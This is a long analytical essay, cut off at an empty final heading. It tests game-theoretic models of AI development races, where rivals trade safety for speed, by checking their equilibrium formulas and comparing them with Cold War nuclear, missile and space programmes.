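# Does the information model of technology races, illustrated by nuclear and space programmes, apply to advanced AI?

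## What the race model claims and where it came from

A technology race model describes mathematically how rivals compete to build a powerful technology first when they can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Economists and political scientists use these models to work out when competition makes an accident likely. One family of models, which began with a 2013 report on artificial intelligence, deals with what the rivals know about each other. Researchers can use these models to study whether two companies building the most capable AI systems would take more or less care if each could see exactly how far along the other was.

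AI companies already have to decide how much information to reveal to each other. In early November 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. The study gives METR's conclusions but omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic had removed to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Seventeen days later, OpenAI published its internal record of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), acknowledged that the figures give "competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

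The two companies were handling slightly different kinds of information. A perplexity score shows how far a developer has progressed, while details of its research methods may show a rival how to catch up. The race model deals only with knowledge of a rival's progress, which does not make a developer better at building the technology.

### Speed against safety

In game theory, a "game" is any situation in which participants' results depend on the others' choices as well as their own. A theorist describes a game by listing the players, their options, what each knows when choosing, and how much each values every possible outcome.

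*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams trying to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability, meaning how good it is at building the technology before precautions slow it down, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's performance is its capability minus its safety level, so safety trades off directly against speed. The team with the highest performance wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works without causing a disaster, so a team that picks 0.8 accepts a one-in-five chance of disaster if it wins.

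A team's temptation to cut precautions depends on the stakes. A team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster, whoever causes it, at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 minus its enmity, which is the amount it loses when the rival wins safely instead. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who builds the technology and has no reason to hurry, while a team with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

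If two developers with high enmity have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and a safety level of 0.8 each, the stronger one is ahead, with a performance of 0.1 against −0.1 (only the difference matters). The weaker developer takes the lead by dropping its safety level to 0.5. The stronger one regains it by dropping to 0.6, which raises its chance of disaster from one in five to two in five. The weaker developer then has reason to cut again. Armstrong and colleagues describe rivals gradually reducing their precautions in this way until they reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone.

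An equilibrium may not be good for anyone. Both developers in the example would do better if both stayed at 0.8, but if one cuts, the other does better by cutting too. A race to the bottom occurs when rivals cut safety in response to each other until the risk is high for all of them. The gradual cutting illustrates how they might get there, but in the model each player chooses only once, without seeing what the others chose.

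### Three information conditions

The models have three information conditions, which differ in what developers know about capabilities. Under no information, no developer knows any capability, including its own. Under private information, each developer knows only its own capability. Under public information, every developer knows everyone's capability. In all three conditions, developers know the range from which capabilities are drawn and how strong the enmity is. They never observe the safety level a rival has chosen, so they must infer it from what the rival would sensibly do.

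The equilibrium is harder to work out under private information, because a developer doesn't know its rival's capability and can't respond to it. It needs a plan that does best on average against all the rivals it might be facing. Theorists call a set of such plans a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the 2013 model, uses that term only for the private case and "Nash equilibrium" for the other two.

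In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the truth to assume that a developer does not know its own capability, because organisations knew what people and resources they had but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. The assumption fits less well now that OpenAI can plot its models from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 on a single graph, although a company with a good record of its progress may still not know how much further it has to go.

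*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a draft that extends the 2013 model, gives the clearest account of what the other two conditions would mean in AI. Emery, Park and Trager consider private information the more realistic, because a company or government knows its own results precisely, guesses at those of others, and has a strong incentive to keep its position secret. Public information would hold if universities drove progress in the open, if allied states shared what they had, or if spying made secrets impossible to keep.

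OpenAI's disclosure moves the field only part of the way towards public information. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), perplexity covers only the first stage of training, and scores from different companies are hard to compare because their data and ways of splitting up text differ. A rival can track OpenAI's progress more easily than it can measure the capability gap (the leader's capability minus the follower's), which is what rivals respond to in the model when information is public.

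### A model of AI races with military examples

Armstrong and colleagues wrote in a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford that they had designed their model initially for races to build AI. They added that it could apply to other technologies where reaching the goal first brings a large advantage. The Cold War examples in the current version (missiles, satellites and atomic bombs) came later.

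Emery and colleagues also wrote about AI. They modelled "firms or states" competing to build transformative AI, and they disputed two assumptions of the 2013 model that they called extreme. The first was that the team with the highest performance always wins, however small its lead. They argued that real research involves luck, and that progress might come from more computing power or from an undiscovered algorithm. They introduced decisiveness, which measures how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. It ranges from zero, where the race is a coin toss, to infinity, where the slightest lead guarantees a win, as in the 2013 model. The second assumption was that only the winner can cause a disaster. In an extension, they let the loser's safety level affect the risk too.

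The journal version, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), followed a year later. It addresses scholars of international conflict, so it leaves out the firms and replaces transformative AI with a significant military technology, giving a powerful AI system and a new biological weapon as examples. The core of the mathematics hardly changed, and the payoffs, the rule for winning and the values in the main simulation are the same.

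The nuclear, missile and space programmes appear chiefly under the heading "Empirical Illustrations", after the article's main results. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite the Manhattan Project and the Soviet biological weapons programme in defending their rule for winning, but that rule was already in the AI draft. They did not fit any part of the model to data from these programmes. The cases can make the model more or less believable as a description of how rivals behave, but they do not affect its logic.

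Theorists still use this kind of model for AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries racing to superintelligence, with a similar rule for winning and similar payoffs. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), AI companies can observe each other's internal progress only after a delay, called the deployment lag.

### When more information is safer

The best-known summary of this work, that information makes races more dangerous, comes from the abstract of the 2013 report, where Armstrong and colleagues wrote that danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. They qualified this in the body of the report, where they found that having no information was always safest, but that public information could be safer than private information when enmity was low and capabilities were drawn from a narrow range.

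The EA Forum's encyclopedia-style entry *AI race* gives a narrower version, in which danger rises when rivals move from no information to either private or public information. This is a fair account of the 2013 result, but it offers little guidance for AI companies. They cannot forget what they know about their own models, so in practice they choose between private and public information.

On that choice, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is safer except when decisiveness is high, which is nearly the opposite of the popular summary. Their reason is that news of a rival's capability can make a developer more or less careful. Two developers who discover that they are far apart compete less, since the follower has little hope of winning by cutting corners and the leader has little to fear. Two who discover that they are close have a strong reason to cut corners if a small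 lead is likely to decide the race. If luck matters a lot, even close rivals gain too little from a small lead to justify the added risk of disaster.

Secrecy can also be dangerous. A developer with low capability that does not know its rival's capability will suspect that it is behind and take risks to catch up, even when the rival is just as weak or too far ahead for the risks to help. In the article's main simulation, which assumes high enmity, private information is riskier than public information until decisiveness reaches about 6, where a performance lead of 0.1 gives roughly a 65 per cent chance of winning. Above that, public information is riskier.

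So the model's warning about openness applies only when rivals are close, badly want to avoid losing, and believe that a slight edge will decide the race. Dropping these conditions could do harm because, as the EA Forum entry points out, a belief that ignorance is safer might encourage a culture of secrecy that stops rivals from building trust.

### Three tests of transfer

The model came from AI research but may still be wrong about AI. In a plain-language post about their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against relying heavily on any single model, including their own, and urge readers to check its assumptions against real races. For AI, this requires three tests.

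One question is whether AI falls in the model's dangerous region, where decisiveness and enmity are high and the capability gap is small. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate low decisiveness with the early stages of research and high decisiveness with the final stages or a well-established field. In 2023, they cited experts who thought human-level AI was still decades away, and warned that unfounded hype about rapid progress could add to the risk. If AI has since moved from an early stage to a late one, the model would now favour secrecy over openness.

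Another question is whether the model's assumptions hold. It assumes two rivals with fixed capabilities who each choose a safety level once, cannot decide what to reveal, and agree on how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues list several of these as simplifications for later work to remove. A false assumption matters here only if correcting it would change which information condition is safer, or would show that the choice between public and private information leaves out something more important.

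The last test is whether developers behave as the model predicts. In their post, Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that leading AI companies regularly published their capability results and still invested heavily in safety research, contrary to what the 2013 model would suggest. They attribute this to uncertainty about how the technology will develop, which keeps decisiveness low. The same behaviour would fit companies that did not much mind losing to each other, or that published results without revealing how close they really were. A sharper test would need records of what developers did with their precautions after learning something new about a rival's position.

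## Solving the model under three information conditions

Comparing the race model with real races requires numerical predictions, which come from solving for the equilibrium safety levels. In the 2013 model, where the better performance always wins, this takes a few lines of algebra for each information condition. Adding luck makes the equilibrium harder to find, and the published solution for private information contains an error that affects the main comparison.

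### Payoffs and timing

Each of two developers has a capability x, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and the capability range μ. After learning what the information condition allows, each chooses a safety level s at the same time as the other. Each developer's performance is then x − s.

If developer A races against developer B, A's expected payoff is

s_A × P(A wins) + (1 − η) × s_B × P(B wins)

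where η is enmity (Armstrong and colleagues write it as e). If both have the same safety level s, winning is worth s and losing is worth (1 − η)s, so the prize for winning is ηs. The prize shrinks as precautions fall, because a probable disaster leaves less worth winning.

If a developer cuts its safety level by a tiny amount ε, it takes on an extra risk of ε in every race it would have won anyway, but it also turns some narrow defeats into victories, each worth the prize. At the equilibrium safety level, the loss from the extra risk equals the gain from the extra victories. Information matters because it changes how likely a developer thinks it is to win and how many narrow defeats it thinks it could reverse.

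The capability range, μ, also matters because safety levels only run from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.5, a developer that drops all its precautions gains more performance than the largest possible difference in capability. If μ is 10, dropping them all rarely changes the winner.

This example again uses the developers with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. It sets enmity at 0.9 and the capability range at 1.44, the values in the main simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

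### No information

Developers who know no capabilities, not even their own, are in identical positions. They choose the same safety level and each expects to win half the time, so a cut of ε costs ε/2. The cut changes the result only if the rival's capability is higher by less than ε, which has a probability of about ε/μ. Each reversed defeat is worth ηs, so the gain is εηs/μ. Setting this equal to the cost gives

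s = μ/(2η)

with a maximum of 1. In the example both developers choose 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20 per cent whoever wins.

### Private information

A developer that knows only its own capability x beats any weaker rival, because performance rises with capability in equilibrium. The chance of meeting a weaker rival is x/μ, so cutting safety by ε brings an expected loss of εx/μ. This loss is small for a weak developer, which seldom wins and so seldom suffers from its own carelessness.

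The gain depends on how tightly the rivals' performances are packed. Stronger developers use part of their advantage to buy safety, so a rival's lead in performance is smaller than its lead in capability. If each extra unit of capability adds an amount a to the safety level, a cut of ε overtakes all rivals within ε/(1 − a) in capability. The gain is then ηs × ε/[(1 − a)μ]. Setting it equal to the cost gives ηs = x(1 − a), and substituting s = ax gives a = 1/(η + 1). The equilibrium safety level is therefore

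s = x/(η + 1)

again with a maximum of 1. In the example the stronger developer chooses 0.47 and the weaker 0.37. The stronger one wins, with a 53 per cent chance of disaster. It would have chosen 0.47 against a rival with a capability of 0.1 too, since it cannot tell the difference.

### Public information

When both developers know both capabilities, the leader can be only as careful as the follower's temptation to overtake allows. Suppose the leader has a safety level of s and the capability gap is Δ. To draw level, the follower must choose s − Δ, and a win at that safety level is worth s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − η)s. The follower has no reason to overtake as long as s − Δ is no more than (1 − η)s, so the most careful the leader can be is

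s = Δ/η

with the usual maximum of 1. In the example the gap is 0.2, the leader chooses 0.22 and the chance of disaster is 78 per cent. Two developers with capabilities of 1.3 and 0.3 would be much safer. Their gap exceeds the enmity, so the leader takes full precautions and the risk is zero. Under private information, the same leader would choose 0.68 to guard against a strong rival that does not exist.

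When rivals discover that they are far apart, it is mainly the leader that takes more care. Emery-Xu and colleagues calculate that the follower's safety level is 1 − η times the leader's, which comes to 0.02 in the close race and 0.1 in the lopsided one, so the follower remains reckless even when it is far behind. In the 2013 model, this recklessness does no harm only because the follower never wins.

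### Two weak rivals or two close ones

Averaging the risk over every possible pair of capabilities gives the overall risk of disaster. The formulas below slightly simplify Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for two teams.

| Information | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Average risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | μ/(2η) | 1 − μ/(2η), or 0 if μ is at least 2η |
| Private | x/(η + 1) | 1 − 2μ/[3(η + 1)] if μ is below η + 1; otherwise (η + 1)²/(3μ²) |
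| Public | Δ/η | 1 − μ/(3η) if μ is below η; otherwise η/μ − η²/(3μ²) |

In all three conditions, risk falls or stays at zero as the capability range widens or enmity declines. When the range is close to zero, capability hardly matters and developers take almost no precautions. Which of private and public information is safer depends on both quantities:

| Enmity (η) | Capability range (μ) | None | Private | Public |
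|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 1.44 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

Public information is riskier in the first two rows because disasters arise from different kinds of race under the two conditions. Under private information, only weak developers take risks, and a weak developer wins only if its rival is also weak. As the range μ widens, the chance that both fall below a fixed level shrinks in proportion to 1/μ². Under public information, rivals take risks when they are close, however strong they are, and the chance of that shrinks only in proportion to 1/μ. Widening the range from 2 to 10 therefore cuts the private risk by a factor of 25 but the public risk by a factor of only about four.

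The ranking reverses in the last row, where the capability range is 0.5. Even the strongest possible developer chooses a safety level of only 0.33 under private information, because no developer has enough capability to feel secure. Under public information, a leader with a gap of 0.25 raises its level to 0.5. The formulas imply that public information is safer than private information whenever enmity is below 1 and the capability range is no larger than the enmity. When enmity is exactly 1, the two conditions are equally risky up to a capability range of 1, and public information is riskier beyond that.

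Developers would prefer the safest condition if they could choose before learning their capabilities. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* derives the average payoff under public information, which for two developers is (1 − η/2) times the winner's expected safety, where η is enmity. The same formula applies in the other conditions because each developer wins half the time. With η = 1 and a range of 2, the average payoff is 0.50 with no information, 0.33 with private information and 0.29 with public information.

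Emery-Xu and colleagues also give a condition for public information to be riskier when decisiveness is unlimited, which is the 2013 case. They print it as

μ > [(η + 1)³ + η²]/(3η)

but the cube should be a square. For a capability range of at least η + 1, comparing the formulas for public and private risk gives

μ > [(η + 1)² + η²]/(3η)

With an enmity of 1, the printed formula gives a threshold of 3, but the table shows that public information is already riskier at a range of 2. With an enmity of 0.5, the correct threshold is 1.67, not the printed 2.42. The cube also appears in the 2022 draft by Emery and colleagues and in the August 2023 draft by Emery-Xu and colleagues, so the journal's typesetters did not introduce it. The misprint understates how often public information is the riskier condition in a race without luck.

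When enmity is above about 0.62, the corrected threshold falls below η + 1. Public information is then riskier at every range above η + 1, and the break-even point must be calculated from the formulas for narrower ranges. For an enmity of 0.9, it is almost exactly 1.44. The main simulation uses these values, so private and public information are equally risky there under the 2013 model, as a label on the graph in the August 2023 draft confirms. Any difference between them in that simulation must come from luck.

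### Why it is safer not to know one's own capability

In the 2013 model, learning its own capability never makes a developer more careful, even if it learns that it is strong. Under private information, the most careful developer is the one with the highest possible capability, which chooses μ/(η + 1). With no information, every developer chooses μ/(2η). Since enmity (η) is at most 1, 2η is at most η + 1, so an uninformed developer is at least as careful as the strongest informed one.

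An informed developer with the highest possible capability is almost certain to win, so it loses twice as much from a cut in safety as an uninformed developer with an even chance. But the informed rivals just below it are close together in performance, so the cut protects it against more of them than it would if everyone had chosen the same safety level. At an enmity of 1, this closeness exactly doubles the gain from a cut, and the strongest informed developer is just as careful as an uninformed one. At lower enmities the gain more than doubles, so the strongest informed developer takes more risk than an uninformed one. Weaker informed developers have less to lose from a cut and take even more risk.

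The same formulas show that, in the 2013 model, a race is at least as safe when teams have no information as when information is public. For races with luck, Emery and colleagues support that comparison only with graphs for extreme values of enmity and capability range, and they call this a proof sketch.

### Adding luck

Emery-Xu and colleagues replace the rule that the better performance always wins with a logistic contest function, an S-shaped curve that turns a lead into a probability:

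P(A wins) = e^(m·k_A) / [e^(m·k_A) + e^(m·k_B)]

Here k is performance and m is decisiveness. Only the difference between the two performances matters. Economists often use ratios of effort instead, but Emery and colleagues found that a ratio form gave averages that diverged to infinity.

With luck, the public-information safety levels have no general closed formula. The article does not single out exactly tied rivals, but a formula for them follows from its payoffs. Tied developers choose the same safety level and each wins half the time, so a cut of ε costs ε/2. The logistic curve has a slope of m/4 at a tie, so the cut raises the chance of winning by mε/4. Multiplying by the prize gives a gain of mεηs/4, and setting this equal to the cost gives

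s = min(1, 2/(mη))

With an enmity of 0.9, tied rivals behave as follows:

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a performance lead of 0.1 | Safety level of tied rivals | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 62% | 0.44 | 56% |
| 10 | 73% | 0.22 | 78% |
| 20 | 88% | 0.11 | 89% |

Tied rivals take full precautions until decisiveness passes 2/η, or about 2.2 here. Beyond that point, doubling decisiveness halves their safety level. The formula does not include the capability range, because how far apart two developers might have been does not affect their choices once they know they are tied.

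When the rivals are not tied, both must satisfy their own balance of cost and gain. If p is the leader's chance of winning, and neither developer is at the maximum safety level, the conditions are

m(1 − p) × [s_leader − (1 − η)s_follower] = 1

mp × [s_follower − (1 − η)s_leader] = 1

For capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and a decisiveness of 5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.52 and the follower chooses 0.39. The leader wins 59 per cent of the time, and the risk of disaster is 53 per cent, down from 78 per cent without luck. Both developers are more careful when luck plays a part, because cutting precautions only modestly improves a developer's odds of winning.

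In Proposition 4, Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that under no information and private information, risk always rises with decisiveness unless the risk is zero. For public information, they conclude only that risk is higher when decisiveness is unlimited than when it is close to zero. In their simulations, risk under public information rises steeply with decisiveness, then declines slightly once decisiveness passes 20.

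The decline looks odd, but the same pair of developers can explain it. At a decisiveness of 20 the leader's safety level is 0.23 and the follower's is 0.09. The follower still wins 23 per cent of the time, and it is much the more dangerous winner, so the overall risk is about 80 per cent. With unlimited decisiveness the follower never wins, and the risk drops back to 78 per cent. (Letting the loser cause disasters as well raises the risk further.)

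### The crossover and an error behind it

Under Proposition 5, races are always safer with no information than with private information, but whether private or public information is safer depends on decisiveness. When decisiveness is low, races are perfectly safe in every information condition, as Emery-Xu and colleagues note in their plain-language post.

The support for the crossover near a decisiveness of 6 is numerical. Emery and colleagues report the winner's expected safety on either side of it. At a decisiveness of 4 this is 0.64 under private information and 0.69 under public information, and at 7 it is 0.55 and 0.53. (The draft prints an enmity of 0.2 beside these figures, but they match the 0.9 used in its graph.)

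Emery-Xu and colleagues explain the crossover by how quickly developers adjust their safety levels as luck matters more. As decisiveness falls, laggards win more often, which adds risk, but developers also gain less by cutting precautions. Under public information, the most dangerous races are between close rivals, whose chances of winning depend heavily on small differences. These rivals raise their safety levels quickly once small differences stop being decisive. Under private information, a developer has to consider rivals at every distance, most of them too far ahead or behind for a small cut in precautions to matter, so it adjusts more slowly.

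The private-information figures come from this formula:

s(x) = ∫ F(c)^η dc / F(x)^η, with the integral running from −∞ to x and a maximum of 1

F(c) is the probability that a rival's capability plus random luck is less than c. The formula correctly reduces to x/(η + 1) when there is no luck, but otherwise it does not solve the game the article describes. The contest function adds luck to performance, whereas the formula adds it to capability. The formula therefore treats a lucky rival as if it had been stronger from the start and had chosen its safety level accordingly.

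The difference matters because stronger developers choose higher safety levels under private information, which shrinks their lead in performance. If everyone chose the same safety level, a lead in capability would be an equal lead in performance. With an enmity of 0.9 and no luck, however, a capability lead of 0.1 becomes a performance lead of only about 0.05. The formula measures luck against capability, so it gives luck roughly half the weight it should. In effect, the article compares a public race with a private race that is about twice as decisive.

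A direct check confirms that the formula is not an equilibrium. At a decisiveness of 4, it gives a developer in the middle of the capability range a safety level of 0.54. If its rivals also follow the formula, this developer loses 0.52 per unit from a small cut in safety and gains only 0.39, so it would do better by being more careful.

Solving the game numerically, with luck added to performance in every condition, gives much lower risks under private information:

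| Decisiveness (m) | None | Private, published formula | Private, corrected | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 36% | about 23% | 31% |
| 7 | 7% | 45% | about 38% | 47% |

Having no information is still the safest condition. But at these values of enmity and capability range, private information is now safer than public information on both sides of the supposed crossover near 6, so the two do not switch order there.

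The correction covers only one level of enmity and one capability range, so it does not show that secrecy is safer in general. Under the 2013 formulas, which involve no luck, openness is still safer when the capability range is narrow and enmity is below 1. The result that luck makes close rivals more careful when they know each other's capabilities also still holds. But Emery-Xu and colleagues also concluded that openness is safer than secrecy except when decisiveness is high. Their main simulation does not support that conclusion once luck enters both conditions in the same way, so low decisiveness alone is not enough reason to prefer disclosure.

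## Testing the model on the nuclear and space programmes

With the main simulation in doubt, the argument for openness depends more on history. Emery-Xu and colleagues sort four episodes into a two-by-two table by what the rivals knew about each other and how far the follower was behind a capable leader. Each entry gives the risk the follower took.

| Information | Small capability gap | Large capability gap |
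|---|---|---|
| Private | Low risk: South Africa's nuclear weapons | High risk: the missile race of the 1950s |
| Public | High risk: the space race | Low risk: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

In the model, weak developers cut precautions when information is private, and close rivals do so when it is public. A follower close to a capable leader is not weak, so the model predicts that it would cut precautions under public rather than private information.

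Checking an entry requires evidence of what each side knew, how wide the gap really was, and whether anyone gave up precautions. In the model, a developer can go faster only by lowering its safety level. A frightened government can also spend more money or build more weapons, and neither shows that it cut safety.

### One case for each prediction

Emery-Xu and colleagues call their cases illustrations, which is a reasonable defence of the table because illustrations do not have to prove anything. But they also write that their analysis "can explain the behavior of laggard states", and they conclude that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous missile race by credibly sharing its capabilities. These causal claims need evidence that information made the difference.

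One case per cell cannot test the model, because the four episodes differ in much more than information and capability gap. One is a treaty that nearly every country has joined, and another is a weapons programme with no nuclear rival. Anyone who picks cases after working out the predictions can also leave out the ones that do not fit. Comparing the same rivals before and after one of them learned something is more informative, since most other things stay the same. The missile race, the race to the Moon and the atomic bomb project each allow this comparison.

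The public row also has a problem that historical evidence cannot fix. In the solved model, a follower with high enmity stays reckless however far behind it is. With a decisiveness of 5 and the enmity of the main simulation, its safety level even falls as the gap widens, from 0.44 in a tie to 0.34 when the gap is 1. A distant follower's caution is therefore better evidence of low enmity than of a wide gap.

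### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of these missiles as early as 1959. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND research institute, recalled that experts believed they "were again in a desperate race with a powerful, totalitarian opponent" (quoted in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022).

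They were wrong, because in 1961 the United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, as Emery-Xu and colleagues report. The missile gap was in the Americans' favour, according to American Heritage.

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that Khrushchev hoped to discourage the United States by appearing to be far ahead. In their account, because he offered no proof, the Americans concluded only that they themselves were weak, and pursued a risky strategy to catch up. The explanation of Khrushchev's motive is persuasive, but the explanation of the American response does not fit the model. In the model, a developer under private information takes risks because it knows its own capability is low. The Americans knew their own programme well and misjudged the Soviet one. The private condition cannot represent a successful bluff, because it gives every developer an accurate idea of the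 range of possible rivals.

Not everyone in the US government believed the bluff. President Eisenhower had photographs from U-2 spy planes that showed no mass deployment, and he resisted demands for a crash programme. The Air Force, which stood to gain the most from a build-up, gave higher estimates than the Army and Navy.

The missile build-up mainly increased the number of weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish races to invent a technology from races to accumulate existing weapons, and say that their model is about invention. Producing a thousand missiles is accumulation, and although it may have made war more dangerous, it does not show that engineers took fewer precautions.

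The best test came in 1961, when satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had fewer missiles than the United States had feared. If that mistaken belief was driving the American build-up, correcting it should have slowed the build-up. Instead, the United States went from 40 missiles to more than 1,000 by 1965. Many were already on order, but President Kennedy's government settled the final number knowing that it was ahead. Fear of a missile gap helped to start the programme, but the programme continued for other reasons.

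In October 1961 the Kennedy government also publicly announced its nuclear superiority. According to the table, a follower that everyone knows to be far behind should take few risks. But a year later Khrushchev put nuclear missiles in Cuba. Historians disagree about how much he did so to make up for the missile gap and how much to protect Cuba from invasion. The danger was also war, not the kind of accident in the model. Still, the case counts against the idea that openness about a wide gap calms the weaker side.

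The worst known safety failure of the missile race happened in the Soviet programme. In October 1960 a new missile exploded on its launch pad in Kazakhstan and killed more than 70 people, including Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces. Nedelin wanted a launch before the anniversary of the Russian Revolution and had let technicians keep working around the fuelled rocket. The Soviet leaders knew how few missiles they had, so this is a much better example of a weak developer cutting precautions than anything on the American side. Emery-Xu and colleagues do not use it, but it supports their private-information prediction, though the anniversary was part of the reason for the hurry.

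Secrecy does not always make a rival look stronger than it is. Wohlstetter (1974) studied American forecasts and found that, after the brief missile-gap period, the United States generally underestimated the size of future Soviet forces. Anyone who argues for openness on the grounds that secrecy exaggerates fear would have to explain this later underestimation.

The *Bulletin* article draws a more limited lesson. It calls programmes based on a false belief in a close rival "mistaken sprints" and recommends gathering more intelligence on other states' capabilities and intentions. Better intelligence would have helped in the 1950s, and gathering it does not require anyone to publish anything.

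### South Africa's secret bomb

South Africa worked on nuclear weapons from 1971 until it dismantled them in 1990 and 1991. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that South Africa avoided provoking a race by hiding its progress. They write that it assembled its first "thermonuclear weapon" in 1979 and five more by 1990.

The count of six is correct, but South Africa's bombs were fission weapons, not thermonuclear ones. They fired one piece of enriched uranium into another, as the Hiroshima bomb did. A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, uses a fission explosion to set off a far larger fusion one. The error affects where the case belongs in the table. A country with hydrogen bombs might have counted as close to the superpowers, but South Africa, with six simple fission bombs, was more than thirty years behind them, which is not a small gap.

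The United States and the Soviet Union knew about South Africa's nuclear programme before it had produced a usable bomb. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. The Soviet Union told the United States, and the two pressured South Africa into abandoning the test. But outsiders did not know how many weapons South Africa went on to build, or when, until President F. W. de Klerk disclosed them in 1993.

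South Africa does seem to have been careful, for example by storing the two halves of each weapon in separate vaults. But none of its neighbours was trying to build a bomb, so it had little to gain from cutting precautions, whatever others knew about its programme. Its leaders wanted a few weapons mainly to deter Soviet-backed forces in the region and to draw in Western help if those forces attacked. The case therefore shows that a secret programme can be safe, but not that secrecy was the reason.

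### A treaty and a crash programme

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, allows five states to keep nuclear weapons. The others promise not to acquire them, and accept inspections in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the wide gap between these groups is publicly known, so a race would be futile for a state without weapons. They give Argentina and Brazil as examples of states that could build a bomb but have chosen not to. They add that a weak state such as North Korea tries to build one only where enmity is very high.

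The gap is certainly public, but the exact size of the stockpiles is less public than the article implies. The treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to declare their warheads, and the figures for Russia and China are outsiders' estimates. Members also have many other reasons to stay out of a race, including sanctions, the protection of a nuclear ally and the cost of a weapons programme. The model cannot separate the effect of these reasons from the effect of information, because it assumes that everyone is already racing.

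Argentina and Brazil fit another part of the table better. Argentina did not join the treaty until 1995, and Brazil not until 1998. In the 1970s and 1980s they were regional rivals of similar ability, and both secretly learned to enrich uranium, the hardest step towards a bomb. They then began to show each other their plants, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect them. The table marks public information between close rivals as dangerous, but here the rivalry faded. The model can explain this if enmity was low, which it probably was by then because elected governments had replaced the military ones. But that explanation again makes enmity the important factor.

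The Soviet Union after Hiroshima is a harder case for the table. Everyone knew that the Americans had a bomb and the Soviets did not. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview*, David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet project, says it had been laboratory work until Stalin turned it into a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima. In January 1946 Stalin told its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, to spare no expense, although the war had devastated the country. By 1951, Holloway says, the programme involved more than 600,000 people, many of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

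It cut precautions as well as spending heavily. From 1949 the Soviet plutonium works in the Urals poured radioactive waste into the Techa river, from which thousands of villagers took their water. This follower was far behind, knew it, and took more risk, as the equations lead one to expect when enmity is high. The low-risk entry in the table would mislead anyone who applied it to such a rival. (One could object that the race was over once the United States had a bomb. If so, the model says nothing about the most dangerous period of Soviet development.)

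The Soviet scientists also saved time without adding to the risk. Yulii Khariton, who led the weapon design, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov had copied the American plutonium bomb because they were under pressure to build one quickly. They had the design from spies and knew it worked. The race model leaves out this kind of information, which makes the follower faster and may make it safer too.

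### Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that the launch surprised American leaders, who had underestimated Soviet progress, and prompted Eisenhower to hurry Vanguard, the Navy's delayed satellite project. The United States launched its first satellite four months later.

The Vanguard rocket exploded on its launch pad in December 1957, although a reader could take the account above to mean that it succeeded. The first American satellite, Explorer 1, flew on an Army rocket in January 1958. The Army had tested a similar rocket in September 1956. That rocket could probably have put something into orbit if the Pentagon had allowed it a working final stage, but the government preferred to wait for Vanguard, which had fewer links to the missile programme.

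So the two countries were close, as the table requires, and the United States may have been ahead. It is less clear that Sputnik had its effect by revealing a capability. Both governments had announced satellite plans in 1955, and American intelligence had warned earlier in 1957 that a Soviet launch was possible that year. Eisenhower had not foreseen how much the public would mind coming second. In the model's terms, Sputnik raised enmity at least as much as it changed what the rivals knew. Because both changed at once, we cannot tell from this case which of them mattered.

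The American response was mostly organisational and financial. The government called in the Army's engineers, founded NASA, and from 1964 to 1966 spent more than 4 per cent of the federal budget on the agency. The explosion of Vanguard hurt nobody. The Soviet Union was ahead, but it rushed more obviously and cut corners for the sake of a spectacle. Its engineers built Sputnik 2 in about a month to carry a dog into orbit for the fortieth anniversary of the Revolution. The cabin had enough oxygen for ten days, according to American Heritage, but the temperature control failed and the dog died sooner.

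Emery-Xu and colleagues concede in a note that the space race was probably less risky than many other technology races, but cite the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* as a sign that it still carried some danger. *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, long after the race had ended, so two accidents in 1967 are more relevant.

### The race to the Moon

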